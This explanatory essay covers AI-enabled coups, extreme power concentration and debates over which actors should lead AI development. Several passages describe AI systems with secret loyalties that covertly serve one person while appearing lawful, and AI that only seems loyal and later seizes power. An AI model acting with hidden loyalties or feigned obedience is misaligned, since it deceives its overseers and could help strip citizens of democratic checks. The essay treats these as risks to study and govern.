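As Karnofsky suggested in 2022, a faction inside a country might use AI to take power, and it could do so even if no company or country were far ahead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that one could happen even in established democracies.

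Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. AI that could replace them would remove that limit, and the report describes three ways this could help someone seize power.

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without settling what they should do if an order is illegal. Competition with a rival country could push the army to deploy them before anyone had settled it.
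- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems could appear to serve the law while covertly advancing one person's interests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider leaders of AI projects the greatest risk here, because they may understand the systems much better than the officials who test them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for weapons design, hacking, persuasion or political strategy.

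AI systems with open or secret loyalties are dangerous mainly once governments and armies give them important jobs. Exclusive access to AI could matter earlier, because a project leader might use systems that no institution had yet adopted.

The report estimates that by 2030 one AI project might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Since AI can work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, these copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The calculation assumes that the AI uses computation as efficiently as the human brain. If it needed ten times as much, the figures would be ten times smaller.

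Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect there could be fewer leading projects in future, which would make exclusive access easier to get. Rising costs might force some developers out, and a government might merge the others into a central project. If AI then accelerated research, the leading project could increase its lead over the rest, as Cotra describes. They believe a single project would make a coup significantly more likely, although having several equally capable companies would not remove the danger.

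A coup may need much less force than expected. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power* by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for example by capturing radio stations and announcing that the generals support them. If nobody objects, the announcement becomes true, so a minority can succeed even when most of the army would prefer the old government.

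Davidson applies the same reasoning to automated armies. If 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotters could win. This is a problem for Cotra's proposal that AI should obey the law. Refusing to take part in a coup might not be enough to stop it, and to intervene, the machines would have to judge who the lawful government is.

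Davidson says that mature democracies have historically been robust against military coups, but less so against executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power. He cites Venezuela as a full example and Hungary as a country that has recently moved in that direction. AI could help such a leader outmanoeuvre opponents and replace officials who would refuse to go along. An elected leader also starts with legal authority over the army, which a company executive does not have.

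AI could also help coup leaders keep power. Ordinary coup leaders need supporters to stay in power, and those supporters can turn against them. A leader with enough AI could replace even close allies with AI systems and instruct those systems to pursue the leader's goals far into the future. If the coup took place in the country leading in AI, the new rulers might then dominate the rest of the world.

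All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when the report came out, including robots able to replace soldiers. It depends less on alignment than one might expect because, as the report points out, someone could stage a coup with AI that only appeared loyal, and hold power until the AI took it from them.

### How likely each route is

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay published by Forethought's newsletter and the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

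This figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so the overall probability is lower. If the chance of both were 50%, for instance, worlds where both happen would add 11.5 percentage points to the total risk.

Routes involving a head of government make up more than half of the 23%. The most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percentage points. nonplus considers them less likely mainly because governments can notice when one of their own companies is growing too strong, and can intervene.

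An autocracy overtaking the democracies is one of the largest routes in the estimate, even though China had a small fraction of America's compute in 2026. This is partly because the estimate covers the whole century, and the present lead in chips may not last that long. Also, if a democracy wins the race, someone still has to overcome its courts, legislature and elections before a handful of people can control the future, whereas an autocrat may already have overcome such checks at home.

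nonplus gives wide probability ranges, and describes them as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a route into steps can expose inconsistent beliefs, but small changes to the steps' probabilities can greatly change the result. For example, a three-step route has a 12.5% chance of success if each step has a 50% chance, and nearly 22% if each has a 60% chance. The ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the exact percentages, because the reasons for it do not depend on precise inputs.

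Cotra's concern about companies is partly compatible with this ranking, because she gives no probability that a company will overpower a government, and 8% is a serious risk by most standards. Hadshar has also written a scenario, which she discusses in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in which the executives of one AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. Still, no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

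The disagreement is about whether a government would notice in time and be able to act. nonplus is right that governments have strong means of control. Data centres are large buildings that need a lot of electricity, and the host government can send in the police. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thought that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried that the executive branch might then decide what the most advanced AI was trained to value.

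It is less certain that a government would see the danger coming. In Cotra's scenario, the company may never release its best model, so voluntary government checks before a release would not reveal it. Auditors were also promised at the White House, but they report only to the companies. Even with inside access, it can be hard to tell how far a company has got. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

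The speed of takeoff strongly affects whether a lead could become lasting power. If AI improved twice as fast as normal, officials would have months or years to notice a company pulling ahead. If it improved ten times as fast, the company would make more than two years of ordinary progress in three months, perhaps before a legislature had finished its hearings. A head of government who did notice might also ally with the company instead of stopping it.

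## Arguments about which actors we should hope will lead

Whom to support is a separate question from who is likely to lead. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that most ways of getting transformative AI into "the right hands" also risk speeding up the race, which leaves less time for work on alignment. Urging caution can also backfire, because the people who deserve trust are probably the most likely to slow down when asked, which makes them less likely to win.

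### Caution and competition

Karnofsky had named the two sides of this trade-off in *How to make the best of the most important century?* The "caution" frame concerns how the world develops transformative AI, in particular whether developers rush, and the "competition" frame concerns who develops it. A funder focused on caution might discourage investment in AI and pay for conferences that build trust between the major powers. A funder focused on competition might do almost the opposite, by speeding up AI companies with wise leaders or promoting AI investment in less authoritarian countries.

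The caution frame rests on a ranking of how the transition could go. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome, followed by a world in which rival coalitions with extremely advanced technology expand as fast as they can, and perhaps attack each other for fear that one of them will establish permanent rule. He thought it would be better if countries negotiated limits beforehand, and best if they left time for a long reflection. Haste makes the two worst outcomes more likely, whoever wins. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that the order could change, for example if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

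The choice between the frames depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is harder, haste does more harm and it matters less who wins. Specialists disagree widely about the difficulty. In an informal survey that Karnofsky cited, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others above 95%.

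Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Let the future be worth 1 if our preferred actor leads with aligned AI, 0 if AI is misaligned, and something in between if a rival leads with aligned AI. Now suppose a policy speeds up our preferred actor and raises its chance of leading from 60% to 70%. The table shows how much the policy could add to the risk of misalignment before it did more harm than good.

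| Value of the future if the rival leads | Misalignment risk starts at 10% | Misalignment risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (much worse) | 5.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.9 (slightly worse) | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

Backing a favourite makes most sense when the rival would be much worse. The starting risk matters less, but when alignment is hard, haste probably also adds more risk, so backing a favourite is more likely to exceed the limit on added risk.

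Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition because helping good people beat bad people is more exciting than preventing an accident, and often pays better. He also expected people to be too confident about who the good ones are. In a later Cold Takes essay, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he called the question of who leads "enormously important" but still thought it was generally overrated compared with misalignment.

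The two frames can support the same policy. Someone who mainly fears misalignment might want one country to move quickly now, so that it gains a large enough lead to slow down later. That lead may have to be a year or more. In one of Karnofsky's 2022 hypotheticals, a company could build an automated scientist within three months but would need at least another year to be confident of aligning it. An American developer in that position would be overtaken if it waited a year and China were only six to nine months behind, as Wang estimated in November 2026.

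### The United States or China

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for keeping China behind. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he ranks the actors he worries might use AI to seize or entrench power: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He considers each actor's access to AI, existing political power and any history of repression. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs.

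Amodei argues that only a country with comparably powerful AI could defend itself against AI-controlled drones, hacking and propaganda. He also fears that the feedback loop in AI research could make the leading country impossible to catch. He concludes that an authoritarian country must not develop powerful AI first. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter such a country, because AI might find a way to locate submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, without giving them a clear moment to retaliate.

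He also thinks a balance among several powers would not be enough, because the world could split into autocratic blocs that cannot conquer one another but whose people have no powerful AI with which to resist their rulers. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to become dominant in AI and contain the autocracies. His first recommendation is to stop selling chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to China. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers, and that the critical period will probably fall within those years.

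But Amodei puts democracies second on his list, because a government that needs few people to operate its AI could use it against its own citizens. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright and allow autonomous weapons only with great caution.

Anthropic stands to gain from some of this advice, because it competes with Chinese developers and supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. That is a reason to look at the argument closely, though it counts in Amodei's favour that he put companies like his own on the list.

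Critics think talk of a race adds to the danger. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, warned of Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. The article draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He fears the idea could become self-fulfilling, with each country speeding up because it believes the other is racing.

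The companies' motives do not show that their warning is false. Critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected more directly, arguing that AI competition has no finish line. They also pointed out that followers quickly copy the leader's AI knowledge or distil it from the leader's models. If so, being first might bring only a brief advantage and would not justify large risks.

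This objection is stronger against a crash programme to build AI than against export controls. Chips do not spread to rivals the way knowledge does, and export controls can preserve a lead in chips without any American company building faster. Export controls are therefore easier to reconcile with the caution frame, although they could make China less willing to cooperate. Keeping China behind would not guarantee a good leader. In 2021, when Karnofsky asked which governments were least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's power, he could not name any that he felt great about.

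### A company, a government, and one project or several

People who want the West to lead still have to decide who within it should do so. Amodei considers companies less dangerous than governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal, or at least very suspicious. But he adds that companies could manipulate their enormous numbers of users, and that ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, so it probably can't control something this powerful.

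A government project would have more legal authority and access to the best state security. It would also give control of the most capable AI to the people who control the army and the police, which is worrying if, as nonplus estimated, heads of government are involved in the most likely routes to extreme power.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) merged. Western companies would no longer race each other, but Forethought thinks this benefit could be modest because regulation could restrain the companies anyway and competition sometimes helps safety. For example, competing companies may scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible.

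The merger could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. By pooling its chips, the United States might gain a longer lead and more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the Americans down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the project. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically difficult.

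It is also uncertain whether merging projects would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but thieves would have a stronger motive to attack it. Forethought suspects that merging would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would try harder.

Forethought mainly worries that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. It would also face no commercial pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else might have only much weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. The government could build in checks, such as letting many firms adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But a very powerful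 project might later abandon these checks, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive.

On balance, Forethought guesses that merging would be harmful because of this concentration of power, but it warns readers against being confident either way. A reasonable argument on the other side is that every project that builds AGI is another chance to build a misaligned one. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. Real projects use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together, so having several would add less risk than this suggests. A single project might also move more slowly, which would be a disadvantage in the competition frame and an advantage in the caution frame.

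### An international project

A coalition of governments could spread control more widely than a national project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes one version in unusual detail and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The author tentatively considers such a project feasible but expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The proposal is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought's researchers describe as closer to work in progress and do not currently plan to continue.

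In an interview for Forethought, Rose Hadshar discusses several possible structures for an AGI project, including ones led by the United Nations, one government, private companies or a coalition. One model is Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global satellite communications network from the 1960s. A project modeled on Intelsat would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a scientific experiment. Hadshar also considers which membership and voting rules might make a US-led coalition viable.

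Countries with a vote and a share of the benefits would have less reason to build competing systems, and a leader who wanted to misuse the AI would have to get past several governments. It would be hard to persuade the United States, which already has most of the chips, to give up some control. If China did not join, the two sides could keep racing.

In a later essay, Karnofsky suggested a simpler kind of agreement, in which evenly matched rivals promise in advance to share resources and territory no matter who wins. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of winning everything, but racing brings a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each can expect 40% of the total if they race and 50% if they share. But a country with an 80% chance of winning would expect 64% from racing and might refuse an equal split, so it would be easier to agree before anyone has a clear lead.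 Karnofsky did not know whether anyone could enforce such a promise.

By December 2026 governments had agreed on far less than this. The United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement from the talks included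 this.

Britain's Manchester Compact was still a proposal. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced it on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants countries to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. Such an agreement could make AI safer regardless of who leads, but it would not settle which actors should lead.

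Foreign-policy specialists doubt that much more will follow. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), Brandt and Segal surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations and partner institutions from April to June and received 362 responses. More than 80% of respondents expected little coherence in AI governance by 2035. The most common view was that a deal between the United States and China was the most likely trigger for binding rules among many countries. But 43% thought a binding treaty would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI, so an agreement that reduced racing might also concentrate power in fewer actors. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84% were in North America, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion in China.

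### Whom specialists and the public prefer

Brandt and Segal asked for forecasts, and there is less evidence about what specialists want. Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey on this kind of question, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people knowledgeable about the field in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies. An intermediate goal is more specific than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, but broader than a single project. Rethink Priorities set rules about sharing the results and at first made them available only on request, so they have played little part in public debate. They also predate most of the current competition.

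*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports an older survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, conducted in September and October 2019. The researchers placed high trust in international organisations. But trusting an organisation to govern AI is different from wanting it to develop AI first, and few people in 2019 had to consider companies as powerful as today's.

The American public seems to want both national leadership and shared control. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. When asked whom they would most trust to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above."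 Of those who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

These answers weakly reflect the two frames. Each extra point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the American government, compared with "none of the above", by about 14%, but had no clear effect on support for a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance given to monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23%, and the American government by about 12%. People who fear China may therefore lean toward national control, while those who want oversight may be more open to sharing control with other countries.

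### Karnofsky's later case for competing

Karnofsky joined Anthropic, one of the competitors, in 2025. He explained why in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July. His marriage to Anthropic's president gives him a large financial stake in the company's success. According to the interview's introduction, nobody could see him as independent, wherever he worked.

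Karnofsky disagrees with the many people who think of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but dares not do so alone. He thinks many developers do not believe in the risks or do not mind taking them, and that they would be pleased if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his concerns left the field. He would welcome the slower pace, but believes that losing the most careful people would make things worse overall.

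On this view, a company can legitimately race in order to do better than its rivals. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, attract staff who want to work somewhere responsible, and tell the world what powerful models can do. Karnofsky also thinks partial success helps, because the side with 90% of the resources has usually won in the past, and because several careful companies could use their AI to detect and stop rogue systems built by others.

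No company has close to 90% of the world's AI resources, so the argument supports spreading good safety practices across the industry more than helping Anthropic win. It is also stronger for rogue AI than for power grabs, because careful companies could use their resources to stop a rogue system, but somebody would still have to restrain the companies themselves. Karnofsky recognises this kind of danger, and worries that AI too loyal to its owners might put "psychopaths in charge of the universe".

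Karnofsky's 2021 warnings about overconfidence and lucrative choices apply here too, since every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one. Even if companies are careful, he sees no way to make the risk really low without government rules that bind everyone and end the race.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is a small test of his view. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which could slightly weaken the feedback loop that might widen its lead.

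*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay. This fits Karnofsky's belief that a careful company slowing down alone gains the world little time. But the estimate comes from a model, and a six-week delay cannot show what would happen if Anthropic left the race altogether.

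The delay may set Anthropic back more than it slows the field. If the company were three months ahead and lost the full six weeks, it would lose about half its lead. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used the time to fix a serious security weakness or develop a safeguard that its rivals adopted.
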